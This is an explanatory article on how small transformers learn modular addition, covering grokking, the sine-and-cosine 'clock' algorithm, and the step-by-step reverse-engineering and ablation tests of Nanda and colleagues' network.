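# Reverse-engineering small transformers trained on modular addition: sinusoidal features, grokking and the limits of transfer to large models

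## The task, the network and the late jump in test accuracy

Modular addition means adding two whole numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number p, the modulus. On a clock face, where the modulus is 12, two hours after 11 o'clock is 1 o'clock, because 13 divided by 12 leaves a remainder of 1. Since 2022 researchers have trained small neural networks on this operation and examined their weights, the numbers that training adjusts, to find out how the networks compute their answers. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a trained network's behaviour by the computations its weights carry out. Many of these networks fit their training examples perfectly long before they can answer new ones, a delay that researchers call grokking. In the networks that do generalise, researchers have found sines and cosines, which turn adding numbers into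 adding angles.

### Why researchers chose it

Researchers train networks on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, because they know the right answer for every input and there are few enough inputs to test them all. With a modulus of 113, a common choice in this literature, a and b each take one of 113 values, which makes 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs. A laptop can run all of them through a small network. If someone claims that a certain neuron's output rises and falls in a regular wave as a increases, anyone can check the claim on every possible input, which would be impossible for a network that takes English sentences.

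The network also starts with no information about quantity. In *Grokking*, the paper that began this line of work, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) gave the network each number as a separate symbol, without digits or order, so nothing in the input marks 41 as the neighbour of 42. Any arithmetic structure inside the network must therefore come from training. They compare the task to a Sudoku because the network gets part of an addition table and has to fill in the blanks. The experiments need only one graphics processor, and researchers at Google PAIR call modular addition "the fruit fly of grokking".

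The figure of 12,769 counts 90 + 40 and 40 + 90 as different inputs. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) uses only the 6,328 pairs with a greater than b. When both orders are included and the training set is chosen at random, some of the unseen pairs are training pairs in reverse order. If 30% of pairs are in the training set, a network that memorised them and ignored order would get about 30% of the unseen pairs right without having learned to add. That is far above chance, which is under 1%, but well below the scores these networks eventually reach.

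### From two numbers to a prediction

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers, a and b, modulo 113. Transformers are the architecture behind large language models, and later studies often copy this small one. If a = 90 and b = 40, the sum is 130 and the right answer modulo 113 is 17.

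The input is a sequence of three tokens: "90", "40" and "=". Each number enters as a one-hot vector, a list of 113 entries that are all 0 except for a single 1 in the place that belongs to that number. The embedding matrix $W_E$ has one column of 128 numbers for each possible input, and multiplying it by the one-hot vector for 90 picks out column 90. This column is the embedding of 90, the learned vector by which the network represents it. The network then adds another learned vector that depends only on the token's position in the sequence. If $t_i$ is the one-hot vector at position i and $p_i$ the position vector, the result is

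$$x_i = W_E t_i + p_i.$$

So far no position holds any information about another. The vector at "=" is identical for all 12,769 inputs, and yet the network has to produce its answer there. The attention layer brings the two numbers over. It consists of four heads that work in parallel. Each head scores every position against the "=" position by means of two learned matrices, $W_K$ and $W_Q$, and converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, a conversion called softmax. For head j the weights are

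$$A^j = \mathrm{softmax}\big(x^T (W_K^j)^T W_Q^j\, x_{=}\big).$$

The head then uses these weights to average the vectors at the three positions. It multiplies the average by two more learned matrices, the first of which reduces it to 32 numbers and the second of which expands it to 128 again, and adds the result to the vector at "=". Researchers writing in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series on the internals of transformers, call this running total the residual stream. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output to it.

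Next comes the MLP layer, with 512 hidden neurons. Each neuron forms a weighted sum of the 128 numbers in the stream and applies a function called ReLU, which leaves positive values alone and replaces negative ones with zero. A matrix $W_{out}$ converts the 512 results back into 128 numbers and adds them to the stream. Finally the unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns the stream into 113 logits, one score for each possible answer. Writing h for the stream after attention and leaving out constant terms,

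$$\text{logits} = W_U\big(h + W_{out}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{in} h)\big).$$

The answer with the highest logit is the network's prediction. If training has worked, that is 17.

Accuracy depends only on whether the highest logit belongs to the right answer. The network is trained to reduce the loss, which also depends on how much probability the right answer gets. Softmax turns the 113 logits into probabilities, and the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the right answer's probability. Giving every answer equal probability produces a loss of ln 113, about 4.73, so a higher loss is worse than having no information. The loss can change a lot while accuracy stays the same, so analysts of grokking usually plot both.

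### Training, testing and weight decay

Before training, the researcher divides the pairs into a training set and a test set. Only the training set affects the weights. At each step, a program called the optimiser calculates which way to move each weight to lower the training loss, then shifts it slightly in that direction. The researcher uses the test set to check whether the network has learned addition or only memorised a list of sums. A network that does well on the training set but badly on the test set has overfitted.

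Many training recipes add weight decay, which shrinks the weights at every step. In AdamW, the optimiser that Nanda and colleagues used, this shrinkage is applied in addition to the ordinary update and does not depend on the loss. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, the decay multiplies every weight by 0.999 at each step, so a weight that did nothing to reduce the loss would halve in about 700 steps. A weight can stay large only if the ordinary updates keep offsetting the decay, which favours solutions that get the same result with smaller weights.

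### The discovery of grokking

In January 2022 Alethea Power and four co-authors, all at OpenAI when they did the work, reported networks that benefited from training well after they had begun to overfit. The standard advice is to stop training once the loss on unseen data begins to rise while the training loss keeps falling, because further training seems unlikely to help.

According to press accounts, the team discovered this by accident. Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?* (2024) reports that a team member went on vacation and forgot to stop a training run. MIT Technology Review's *Large language models can do jaw-dropping things. But nobody knows exactly why* (2024) reports that Yuri Burda and Harri Edwards left experiments running for days when they had meant to run them for hours. In both accounts, the network had become accurate on unseen sums in the meantime. The team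 named the effect after "grok", a word the novelist Robert Heinlein coined for an understanding so complete that observer and observed merge.

Power and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on about a dozen operations, including addition, subtraction, division and several polynomials, all modulo 97, and the composition of permutations of five objects. Their most striking curve comes from division with half of the pairs in the training set. Training accuracy came close to 100% in under 1,000 steps, but accuracy on unseen pairs barely rose until about step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to catch up. The loss on unseen pairs rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000, then began to fall.

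The curve is a deliberately extreme case. Power and colleagues switched off weight decay for that run to show how late generalisation can begin. They kept it on in most of their experiments and found that it greatly reduced the amount of data needed to generalise. Long delays were typical when the training set was only just big enough for the network to generalise at all. With more data, the two accuracy curves rose roughly together. The networks never generalised on some operations, and on x³ + xy² + y modulo 97 they only memorised the training data, even when it covered 95% of the table.

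The paper also contains a hint of what the successful networks had learned. Power and colleagues took the output weights of a network trained on modular addition, one vector per number, and plotted them in two dimensions. When they drew a line from each number to the number 8 places further on, the lines traced out a ring. The network had learned this circular arrangement without being given it. Power and colleagues do not say what calculation the network performed with the circle.

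### The 2023 recipe and its curves

Nanda and colleagues set out to answer that, and simplified the set-up first. Their main run used these settings:

| Setting | Value | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Modulus | 113 | 12,769 possible inputs |
| Training set | 30% of the pairs | 3,830 pairs to train on, 8,939 to test on |
| Network | one layer, embedding width 128, four attention heads, 512 MLP neurons | roughly 227,000 weights |
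| LayerNorm | none | leaves out a rescaling step, common in transformers, that would complicate the algebra |
| Optimiser | full-batch AdamW, learning rate 0.001 | every update uses the whole training set, so one epoch (one pass through the data) is one update |
| Weight decay | 1 | each update multiplies every weight by 0.999 |
| Duration | 40,000 epochs | runs far past the point of perfect training accuracy |

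The network has about 59 weights for every training pair, more than enough to memorize the training answers, and at first it appears to do roughly that. Nanda and colleagues repeated the run from five random starting points. Each time, training accuracy soon reached 100% while test accuracy stayed low and test loss high. Then, after around 10,000 epochs, test accuracy rose to nearly 100%, although training accuracy had already been at its maximum for thousands of epochs.

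The result is easy to reproduce. In 575-lab's *Grokking on modular addition*, an independent and undated re-run of the recipe, one network's training accuracy passed 99% at epoch 136, but its test accuracy did not pass 90% until epoch 10,017, about 74 times as many epochs. The run took about 21 minutes on one graphics processor and would take around three hours without one. The exact epoch matters little, because Nanda and colleagues found that it varied with the random start. For readers who want to try the analysis, Nanda and colleagues have published annotated code, and Balcells's *Grokking Modular Addition* (2024) describes replicating their work as a learning exercise.

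### Looking for waves in a list of numbers

The ring in the 2022 plots suggests looking for a circle in the new network's embeddings. If the embeddings go round a circle, each of their 128 coordinates should rise and fall like a wave as the input goes from 0 to 112. The discrete Fourier transform can detect this by writing a list of p numbers as a sum of sine and cosine waves of different frequencies. A wave's frequency k is the number of complete cycles it makes over the length of the list.

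A list of six numbers shows how it works: 11, 4, 2, 7, 2, 4. No wave is obvious in it. The average is 5, which is the constant part. To measure how much of the cosine wave of frequency 1 the list contains, write down that wave at the same six places, which gives 1, 0.5, −0.5, −1, −0.5, 0.5. Multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up:

$$11 + 2 - 1 - 7 - 1 + 2 = 6.$$

Dividing by 3, half the length of the list, gives 2. The cosine of frequency 2 has the values 1, −0.5, −0.5, 1, −0.5, −0.5, and the same procedure gives 12 / 3 = 4. Every sine gives zero, as does the cosine of frequency 3. The list is therefore exactly 5 plus 2 times the first cosine plus 4 times the second. For example, the fourth value is 5 − 2 + 4 = 7.

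For a list of any length p, and for each frequency k below p/2, the cosine and sine amounts are

$$a_k = \frac{2}{p}\sum_{n=0}^{p-1} x_n \cos\frac{2\pi k n}{p}, \qquad b_k = \frac{2}{p}\sum_{n=0}^{p-1} x_n \sin\frac{2\pi k n}{p}.$$

With p = 113 there are 56 such frequencies. A cosine and a sine coefficient for each, together with the constant, make 113 numbers, as many as the original list had, so the transform loses no information. Whether the result is simpler depends on the list. For example, the list 6, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 is very simple, but its transform needs every available frequency. When an analyst transforms the weights of a trained network and finds only a few frequencies with sizeable coefficients, that sparsity is a property of the network, since an arbitrary list would not produce it.

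### What remains to be explained

After training, the network adds correctly modulo 113 using about 227,000 parameters. Its perfect accuracy does not show how it computes the sums, because many different procedures give the same answers. Finding sinusoidal patterns in the embedding does not show this either, because the rest of the network may not use them.

The literature is uneven on how much it takes to establish an explanation. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), a study of multiplication modulo 113 in a one-layer transformer, describes the algorithm for addition as "fully reverse-engineered". Nanda is more guarded in a later review of *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, his first write-up of the work. He says that he and his colleagues did not fully understand some details of even this model, and that people often overrate the result.

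He also says there that the problem was unusually easy because the model was small and the task was a clean algorithmic one. Modular arithmetic is still used as a test bed. For instance, *Sparse Fourier Regularization for Modular Arithmetic Models*, by Dalal, Rathod and Rangamani, describes a way to speed up training by building in a preference for few frequencies. But Mikhail Belkin, who studies the theory of neural networks at the University of California, San Diego, told Quanta Magazine that modular arithmetic is "a drop in the ocean" compared with everything else that networks now do. Explaining the small network still leaves open whether a large one trained on text does anything similar when it does ordinary addition.

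## How sines and cosines can add two numbers

The clock algorithm adds two numbers by adding angles. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) explains it with the example of a meeting that starts at 10 o'clock, lasts three hours and ends at 1. Each hour on the dial takes up 30°, so 10 o'clock is at 300° and three more hours add 90°. The total, 390°, is a full turn plus 30°, which is 1 o'clock. Nanda and colleagues had published the method a few months earlier under the name "Fourier multiplication". It needs only school trigonometry, so one can work it out in full before examining a network.

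### Numbers as points on a circle

Take a circle of radius 1 and place each number n at the angle

$$w_k n, \qquad \text{where } w_k = \frac{2\pi k}{p}.$$

Here the whole number k is the frequency. An ordinary clock dial has p = 12 and k = 1. With k = 2, each step is twice as long, and the numbers go round the circle twice. The point for n has coordinates cos(w_k n) and sin(w_k n), so each coordinate traces a wave of frequency k as n increases.

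Training can put any values in the embedding matrix, including the right cosines and sines, so the network does not have to calculate them.

Taking the remainder needs no separate step either. In the earlier example, 90 + 40 = 130, which is 17 modulo 113. The angle for 130 is larger than the angle for 17 by 113 × 2πk/113 = 2πk, which is k full turns, so both numbers are at the same point on the circle.

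### Adding angles takes multiplication

The next step is to get from the points for a and b to the point for a + b. Rotating the circle by an angle y moves the point (1, 0) to (cos y, sin y) and the point (0, 1) to (−sin y, cos y). The point at angle x is cos x times (1, 0) plus sin x times (0, 1). After the rotation it is at angle x + y, and its coordinates are

$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x\cos y - \sin x\sin y,$$
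$$\sin(x+y) = \sin x\cos y + \cos x\sin y.$$

Setting x = w_k a and y = w_k b gives the cosine and sine of the summed angle. The statement of the algorithm in the paper by Nanda and colleagues has a misprint in the cosine formula, which multiplies cos(w_k a) by itself instead of by cos(w_k b). The formula is correct later in the paper.

Each term on the right is a product of one factor that depends on a and one that depends on b. A weighted sum of the coordinates cannot replace these products, because changing a would change the sum by the same amount whatever b is. With p = 7 and k = 1, for example, changing a from 0 to 1 lowers the cosine of the summed angle from 1 to 0.623 if b = 0, but raises it from 0.623 to 1 if b = 6.

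A transformer has two places where products can arise. An attention head multiplies vectors that depend on the input numbers by attention weights that also depend on them. The hidden neurons can produce products too, because they apply a nonlinear function to a sum. The easiest case to follow is a neuron that squares its input:

$$(\cos x + \cos y)^2 = \cos^2 x + \cos^2 y + 2\cos x\cos y.$$

The last term is one of the products the identities require. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) uses neurons of this kind and gives explicit formulas for weights that solve modular addition without training. Each neuron's waves have an adjustable starting angle, and with suitable angles the unwanted terms cancel across neurons.

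ReLU's bend at zero mixes the two inputs, as squaring does. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) analyzes a network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, cosine-shaped weights and random starting angles. It proves that, for an odd prime modulus and any non-zero frequencies, the probability that the network answers correctly approaches 1 as the number of neurons grows.

A network can avoid multiplication if its neurons apply a sine instead of ReLU. Huang and Li (2025), in *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition*, prove that two such hidden neurons are enough for exact modular addition. A weighted sum can produce the angle w_k a + w_k b, and adding full turns to that angle does not change its sine. ReLU is not periodic, because its output keeps growing as a positive input increases.

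### Scoring every candidate

The network must now turn one point on the circle into a score for each possible answer c. The clock algorithm uses cos(w_k(a + b − c)). When c is the right answer, the angle in brackets is a whole number of turns and the cosine is 1, the highest value a cosine can have. The identity for a difference of angles splits the score into two parts:

$$\cos(w_k(a+b-c)) = \cos(w_k(a+b))\cos(w_k c) + \sin(w_k(a+b))\sin(w_k c).$$

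This formula also contains products, but c is not an input. The network scores every candidate c each time, using fixed weights for each one. For candidate 17, cos(17w_k) and sin(17w_k) are constants, so its score is a weighted sum of the two coordinates already computed. One matrix multiplication can compute all the scores.

If the network runs the method at several frequencies, it can add the results:

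$$\text{logit}(c) = \sum_k A_k\cos(w_k(a+b-c)),$$

where A_k is a positive number that sets how much frequency k counts. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), a recent study of how the learning rule affects the solution, still uses a sum of this form to describe what grokked networks compute.

### Adding 5 and 4 modulo 7

With p = 7 the whole calculation fits on a page. The sum of 5 and 4 is 9, and the remainder is 2. At frequency 1 each step is 360°/7, about 51.4°, so 5 is at 257.1° and 4 is at 205.7°. Their coordinates are

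$$\cos = -0.223,\ \sin = -0.975 \quad\text{for } 5, \qquad \cos = -0.901,\ \sin = -0.434 \quad\text{for } 4.$$

The identities give the coordinates for the sum:

$$\cos: \; (-0.223)(-0.901) - (-0.975)(-0.434) \approx -0.223,$$
$$\sin: \; (-0.975)(-0.901) + (-0.223)(-0.434) \approx 0.975.$$

This is the point at 102.9°, two steps round the circle, the position for the number 2. A candidate's score is the first coordinate times the candidate's cosine, plus the second coordinate times its sine. For candidate 2, the cosine and sine are −0.223 and 0.975, so the score is 0.050 + 0.950 = 1. For candidate 3, they are −0.901 and 0.434, so the score is 0.200 + 0.423 = 0.623.

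The table lists the scores of all seven candidates at frequencies 1, 2 and 3, and their sum with equal weights.

| Candidate c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.223 | −0.901 | 0.623 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.623 | −0.223 | −0.901 | −0.5 |
| **2** | **1** | **1** | **1** | **3** |
| 3 | 0.623 | −0.223 | −0.901 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.223 | −0.901 | 0.623 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.901 | 0.623 | −0.223 | −0.5 |
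| 6 | −0.901 | 0.623 | −0.223 | −0.5 |

With frequency 1 alone, the right answer already has the highest logit, but its neighbours on the circle, 1 and 3, also score well. The margin, the gap between the right answer's logit and the highest wrong one, is 1 − 0.623 = 0.377. With all three frequencies, the margin is 3.5. It more than triples because wrong answers that score well at one frequency score badly at another.

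### The narrow margin at 113

With 113 numbers on the circle, neighbouring points are about 3.2° apart. The cosine is nearly flat around its peak, so the best wrong answers at a single frequency score cos(2π/113), or 0.9985, which is about 0.0015 below the correct answer's score of 1.

The right answer still has the highest logit, so with exact arithmetic accuracy would be 100%. But an error of a thousandth or two in the logits could change the prediction. The loss would also be high, because softmax depends on differences between logits. For the right answer to get ten times the probability of its closest rival, their logits must differ by ln 10, about 2.3. A network with one frequency would have to multiply its scores by nearly 1,500 to reach that difference. This requires large weights, which weight decay penalizes. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal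 Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, note that networks can learn single-frequency solutions but rarely do, which they attribute to the small margins.

Choosing another frequency changes which wrong answers come close but does not widen the gap. At frequency 14, each step moves 14 places around a circle of 113. Eight steps move 14 × 8 = 112 places, one short of a full circle, so numbers that differ by 8 become neighbours. The same arithmetic may explain the ring that Power and colleagues drew in 2022 by joining numbers 8 apart. Their modulus was 97, and a circle of frequency 12 would put those numbers side by side, because 12 × 8 = 96.

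### How several frequencies cancel

Nanda and colleagues use the frequencies from their main network (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) to explain why several frequencies work better than one. Suppose again that the right answer is 17, which scores 1 at every frequency. The candidate 25, which is 8 too high, scores 0.998 at frequency 14 but −0.990 at frequency 35. Adding the two scores gives about 0.01 for 25 and 2 for 17.

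Two frequencies don't clearly separate the right answer from every wrong one. The number 33, which is 16 too high, scores 0.994 at frequency 14 and 0.96 at frequency 35, so its total is only about 0.04 below the right answer's. Frequency 52 separates them, because 33 scores −0.65 there. (The paper gives −0.56, apparently with two digits swapped.) With all five frequencies weighted equally, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answers score 2.59. This increases the margin from 0.0015 to 2.41, so the scores need almost no scaling to make the right answer ten times as probable as the next most probable one.

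The right answer always gets the full score because its distance from a + b modulo p is zero, so its cosine is 1 at every frequency. A wrong answer that is off by d scores cos(2πkd/p) at frequency k. These scores vary with k, and with five frequencies they only partly cancel when added. If the network used every frequency with equal weight, every wrong answer would total exactly −0.5, as in the example with 7.

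To see why, take a wrong answer that is off by d, and let k run from 0 to p − 1. When p is prime, the angles 2πkd/p land once on each of p equally spaced points around a circle. These points balance around the centre, so their cosines add up to zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, derives the corresponding result for complex numbers from the formula for a finite geometric sum. The cosine for k = 0 is 1, so the other cosines must add up to −1. Frequencies k and p − k have identical cosines, so the frequencies from 1 to (p − 1)/2 contribute half of that, −0.5. For p = 113, the right answer would get 1 from each of the 56 frequencies and score 56.

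### Why any frequency works when the modulus is prime

The clock algorithm can use a frequency on its own only if no two numbers share a point on the circle. Frequency 2 doesn't work on a 12-hour dial because each hour takes up 60°. This puts 1 at 60° and 7 at 420°, which is the same point, so the answers 1 and 7 would tie.

At frequency k, two numbers n and m land on the same point of the circle when k(n − m) is a multiple of p. Because p is prime, it must then divide either k or n − m. It cannot divide k, which is between 1 and p − 1, and it cannot divide n − m if n and m are different numbers below p. Every frequency from 1 to p − 1 therefore places the p numbers at p different points. Changing the frequency changes their order around the circle but not the spacing between points, so the single-frequency margin at p = 113 is 0.0015 for every k.

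When the modulus is not prime, the number of distinct points is the modulus divided by the largest factor it shares with the frequency k. McCracken and colleagues give the example of frequency 11, which puts the numbers modulo 66 on six points, with 11 numbers on each, but keeps all the numbers modulo 67 separate.

A frequency that merges numbers can still be useful in combination with others. The network in *The Discrete-Log Clock* multiplies modulo 113 by relabelling the numbers so that multiplication becomes addition modulo 112, which is not prime. One of its four key frequencies, 56, puts all the even labels at one point on the circle and all the odd labels at the opposite point, so on its own it could show only whether the answer's label is odd or even. Another, 47, has no factor in common with 112 and gives each label its own point.

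### Other ways to get the right answer

This derivation proves that the method gives correct answers, but not that any trained network uses it. Establishing that requires examining the network's weights and activations. The explicit formulas in *Grokking modular arithmetic* show only that suitable weights exist, and training might never produce them. *From Approximation to Emergence* similarly notes that a network "need not implement" the paper's version of the formula literally.

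The derivation also doesn't rule out other methods. A large enough network could store the whole addition table. Huang and Li's sine network gets the right answer without multiplying coordinates. Zhong and colleagues describe a "pizza" algorithm that starts from the same circle but averages the two points. It needs only absolute values, which ReLU neurons can easily produce. Finding a circle in the embedding is therefore not enough to show that a network uses the clock algorithm.

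The logits are more useful for distinguishing the clock and pizza algorithms. In the clock algorithm, each candidate's logit depends on a and b only through their sum, so 90 + 40 and 100 + 30 should produce the same 113 logits. In the pizza algorithm, the logits also depend on the difference between a and b, which is 50 for the first pair and 70 for the second.

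## Finding the algorithm in a trained network and testing it

If a network uses the clock algorithm, its embedding should contain a few pairs of cosines and sines, its hidden neurons should produce products of them, and its logits should depend on a and b only through their sum. Nanda and colleagues found all of this in one network, the transformer from their main run with modulus 113. They measured its weights and activations (the values the network computes for a given input) in five steps. They then used ablation, which means deleting or replacing parts of the computation to see what the network's performance depends on.

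### How Nanda arrived at the hypothesis

Nanda found the clock algorithm by studying the trained network, without having it in mind beforehand. Tom Lieberum, one of his co-authors, had reduced the network to a single layer without LayerNorm and noticed that the values inside it were surprisingly periodic. In a 2023 interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, Nanda said that he stared at the weights for a week and a half before he understood the algorithm, and spent another week or two refining his account. He called the algorithm "emphatically not obvious in foresight", although he knew of a DeepMind researcher who had come up with it independently. He told Quanta Magazine that it makes sense "if you're built out of linear algebra".

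Nanda formed his hypothesis by looking at the same network he then tested it on, so some of the agreement between the two was bound to appear. The strongest evidence comes from measurements that could easily have come out differently.

### Step 1: transform the embedding

Nanda and colleagues applied the discrete Fourier transform to each of the 128 rows of the embedding matrix, getting one coefficient per row for each wave. For each wave, they took the square root of the sum of the squared coefficients to measure how much of that wave the embedding contains.

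Six of the 56 frequencies stood out, and the others were negligible. In a matrix of random numbers, all 56 would be about the same size, and a result like that would have ended the search for sinusoids.

Only five of the six frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) play a significant part later in the network. These are its key frequencies, the ones it uses to compute its answer. An analyst who looked only at the embedding would have counted the sixth as well.

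*A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) repeats this step with modulus 97. The top five frequencies held 98.5% of the embedding's energy (the sum of its squared coefficients) in a transformer and about 75% in two networks without attention. Both figures are far above the roughly 10% that five frequencies would hold in a random matrix. One of the transformer's five was frequency 0, which is a constant rather than a wave.

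### Step 2: look for waves in the rest of the network

Attention weights, neuron outputs and logits depend on both inputs, so the values of each fill a 113 × 113 table. A two-dimensional Fourier transform writes such a table as a weighted sum of products of a wave in a and a wave in b. Constants count as waves of frequency 0, so the sum can also include waves in a alone or b alone. There are 12,769 possible products, and the clock algorithm needs very few of them. A large weight on the product of a frequency-14 wave in a and a frequency-35 wave in b would count against the hypothesis that the network uses this algorithm, because the algorithm's trigonometric identities never mix frequencies.

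Nanda and colleagues found only 20 products of significant size in the logits, four for each key frequency: cosine times cosine, cosine times sine, sine times cosine and sine times sine. The neurons they plotted were also periodic, and the first had frequency 42.

The attention heads had an even simpler pattern. They gave the "=" position itself only 0.1% to 0.4% of their attention, so the weight on a and the weight on b added up to almost 1. The weight on a was close to one half plus the difference between two values of a single wave g:

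$$A \approx \tfrac{1}{2} + g(a) - g(b), \qquad \text{where } g(n) = \alpha\cos w_k n + \beta\sin w_k n.$$

Each head had one frequency: 35 for head 0, 52 for head 2, and 42 for heads 1 and 3. To judge the fit, they used the fraction of variance explained, which is

$$1 - \frac{\text{sum of (actual value} - \text{predicted value})^2}{\text{sum of (actual value} - \text{average value})^2}.$$

The attention formula scored between 97.9% and 99.1% on the four heads, where 100% means it reproduces every value and 0% means it does no better than always predicting the average value.

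The formula also shows that some of the multiplication takes place in the attention heads. A head multiplies its attention weight on a by a vector it computes from the embedding of a. The weight contains cos(w_k b) and the vector contains cos(w_k a), so the result contains cos(w_k a)cos(w_k b). Heads 0 and 2 produce such products at frequencies 35 and 52.

Heads 1 and 3 have a different effect. Their coefficients are nearly opposite (α is 0.27 in one and −0.26 in the other), so whenever one head puts more weight on a, the other puts more on b. Both apply these weights to nearly identical vectors, so when the network adds their outputs, the products cancel and leave plain waves in a and in b at all five key frequencies. Nanda and colleagues conclude that these two heads amplify the embedding, and they speculate that the network needs this because weight decay keeps the embedding small. If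 these heads do amplify the embedding, the attention layer supplies products at only two of the five frequencies, and those at 14, 41 and 42 must come mainly from the hidden neurons.

Periodic values are still weak evidence for the clock algorithm in particular, because a network that used the pizza algorithm would have them too.

### Step 3: factor the map from neurons to logits

Two matrices, W_out and W_U, connect the hidden neurons to the logits, with no nonlinear function between them. An analyst can therefore multiply them into one matrix, W_L, with 113 rows and 512 columns. Each column lists how much one neuron raises or lowers the logit of each candidate answer.

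This leaves out a second route to the logits, because the residual stream also carries the attention output past the neurons. Nanda and colleagues tested whether they could ignore this route by replacing what it carried with its average, and then with zero. Accuracy didn't change. The loss rose from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 7.25 × 10⁻⁷ with the average and to 9.12 × 10⁻⁷ with zero, but it was still tiny, so they left the route out. They could not have done the same with the attention heads, because setting their output to zero raised the loss to 24.3.

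In the clock algorithm, the score of candidate c is a weighted sum of cos(w_k c) and sin(w_k c). Every column of W_L should therefore be a mixture of ten waves, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency:

$$W_L \approx \sum_{k} \cos(w_k)\,u_k^T + \sin(w_k)\,v_k^T.$$

Here cos(w_k) stands for the list of 113 values cos(w_k c), and sin(w_k) for the corresponding list of sines. Each u_k and v_k, the ten directions of the analysis, is a list of 512 numbers, one per neuron, that specifies how the neurons feed into the corresponding wave. Subtracting the ten waves from W_L left a remainder whose norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, was less than 0.55% of the norm of W_L. A large remainder would have meant that the network scored candidates in some other way.

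All five frequencies at the output are among the six in the embedding. The embedding and the output matrices share no weights, so they could have settled on different frequencies. If the five were a random draw from the 56 available, the chance of this overlap would be about 1 in 640,000, so the embedding and the output are clearly parts of one mechanism.

### Step 4: read the summed angle from the neurons

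The ten directions can be used to test the hypothesis on the neurons. If the hypothesis is right, then for any pair of inputs a and b, weighting each neuron's output by its entry in u_k and adding up the results should give a multiple of cos(w_k(a + b)). Using v_k instead should give the same multiple of sin(w_k(a + b)). The structure of W_L does not guarantee this, because W_L is the same for every input and does not determine how the neurons' outputs depend on a and b. This was therefore a harder test of the hypothesis than the earlier steps.

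The identity for the cosine of a sum requires a positive cosine product and a negative sine product of equal size. Nanda and colleagues measured these coefficients, together with the variance that a single cosine or sine of the summed angle explains:

| Frequency | Coefficient of cos(w_k a)cos(w_k b) | Coefficient of sin(w_k a)sin(w_k b) | Variance explained, cosine | Variance explained, sine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
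| 14 | 44.6 | −43.6 | 93.2% | 93.5% |
| 35 | 40.7 | −43.6 | 96.8% | 96.5% |
| 41 | 44.8 | −44.8 | 97.0% | 97.0% |
| 42 | 64.6 | −68.5 | 96.4% | 96.4% |
| 52 | 60.5 | −65.5 | 97.4% | 98.2% |

The small mismatches have a meaning. For any coefficients A and B,

$$A\cos x\cos y - B\sin x\sin y = \frac{A+B}{2}\cos(x+y) + \frac{A-B}{2}\cos(x-y),$$

so unequal coefficients make the result depend on the difference between the inputs as well as their sum. At frequency 52, the network computes 63 times the cosine of the sum and −2.5 times the cosine of the difference. The unwanted term is about 4% as large as the wanted one. A much bigger difference term would have pointed away from the clock algorithm. At frequency 14, the unwanted term is only about 1% as large, which is far too small to account for the 6.8% of variance that the single cosine misses. Most of that must lie in smaller components that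 the table in the paper leaves out.

Nanda and colleagues applied the same test to the final logits, fitting them with the sum of A_k cos(w_k(a + b − c)) over the five key frequencies and adjusting only the five coefficients A_k. The formula explained 95% of the variance in about 1.44 million logits, 113 for each of 12,769 inputs.

*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) applies the same step to a diffusion model (a type of image generator) that learned to add numbers presented as pictures. At one layer, waves in a single input largely disappear and products such as cos(w_k a)sin(w_k b) dominate.

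### Step 5: fit the individual neurons

A single neuron's activation can also be compared with a formula made of sines and cosines at one frequency. In the AXRP interview, Nanda listed the nine terms the formula may contain: a constant, the cosine and sine of a, the cosine and sine of b, and the four products of a function of a with a function of b. For each of 433 of the 512 neurons, terms of one key frequency explained more than 85% of the variance.

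These neurons form a separate group for each frequency, and each group's output weights match its frequency. For example, the 44 neurons in the frequency-14 group feed almost exclusively into the cosine and sine of frequency 14 in the logits. Each group represents nine terms, but only two combinations of them, the cosine and sine of the summed angle, affect the logits.

The clock algorithm does not require neurons to specialise in this way. A network could spread each frequency over all its neurons, as long as the totals in step 4 were still correct. Neurons with mixed frequencies would therefore not have refuted the hypothesis, but they would have made the network harder to describe. Specialisation seems common, though. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) also finds a single frequency in each neuron of a two-layer network without attention.

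Values can fit a sine wave well even when they follow a different shape. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) finds that some ReLU networks learn input weights close to square waves, which jump between two values. The best-fitting sine wave explains 8/π², or about 81%, of the variance of a perfect square wave. A threshold of 85% is only about four percentage points higher, so an analyst should plot the values as well as measure the fit.

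### Deleting and replacing parts

All five steps describe the network without changing it. A formula can fit a component closely even if the component has no effect on the answer, so Nanda and colleagues also intervened on the network. The table lists the loss after each change. For comparison, uniform guessing gives a loss of 4.73.

| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.41 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 neurons with their fitted formulas | 2.48 × 10⁻⁷ |
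| Keep only the ten directions in the neuron outputs | 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the key-frequency components of the logits | 7.24 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the cosine and sine of the summed angle in each neuron | 5.54 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Replace the logits with the five-term formula | 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Remove the ten directions from the neuron outputs | 5.27 |

Replacing the 433 neurons with formulas raised the loss by only 3% and left accuracy unchanged, so whatever the formulas miss in those neurons matters little to the network's performance.

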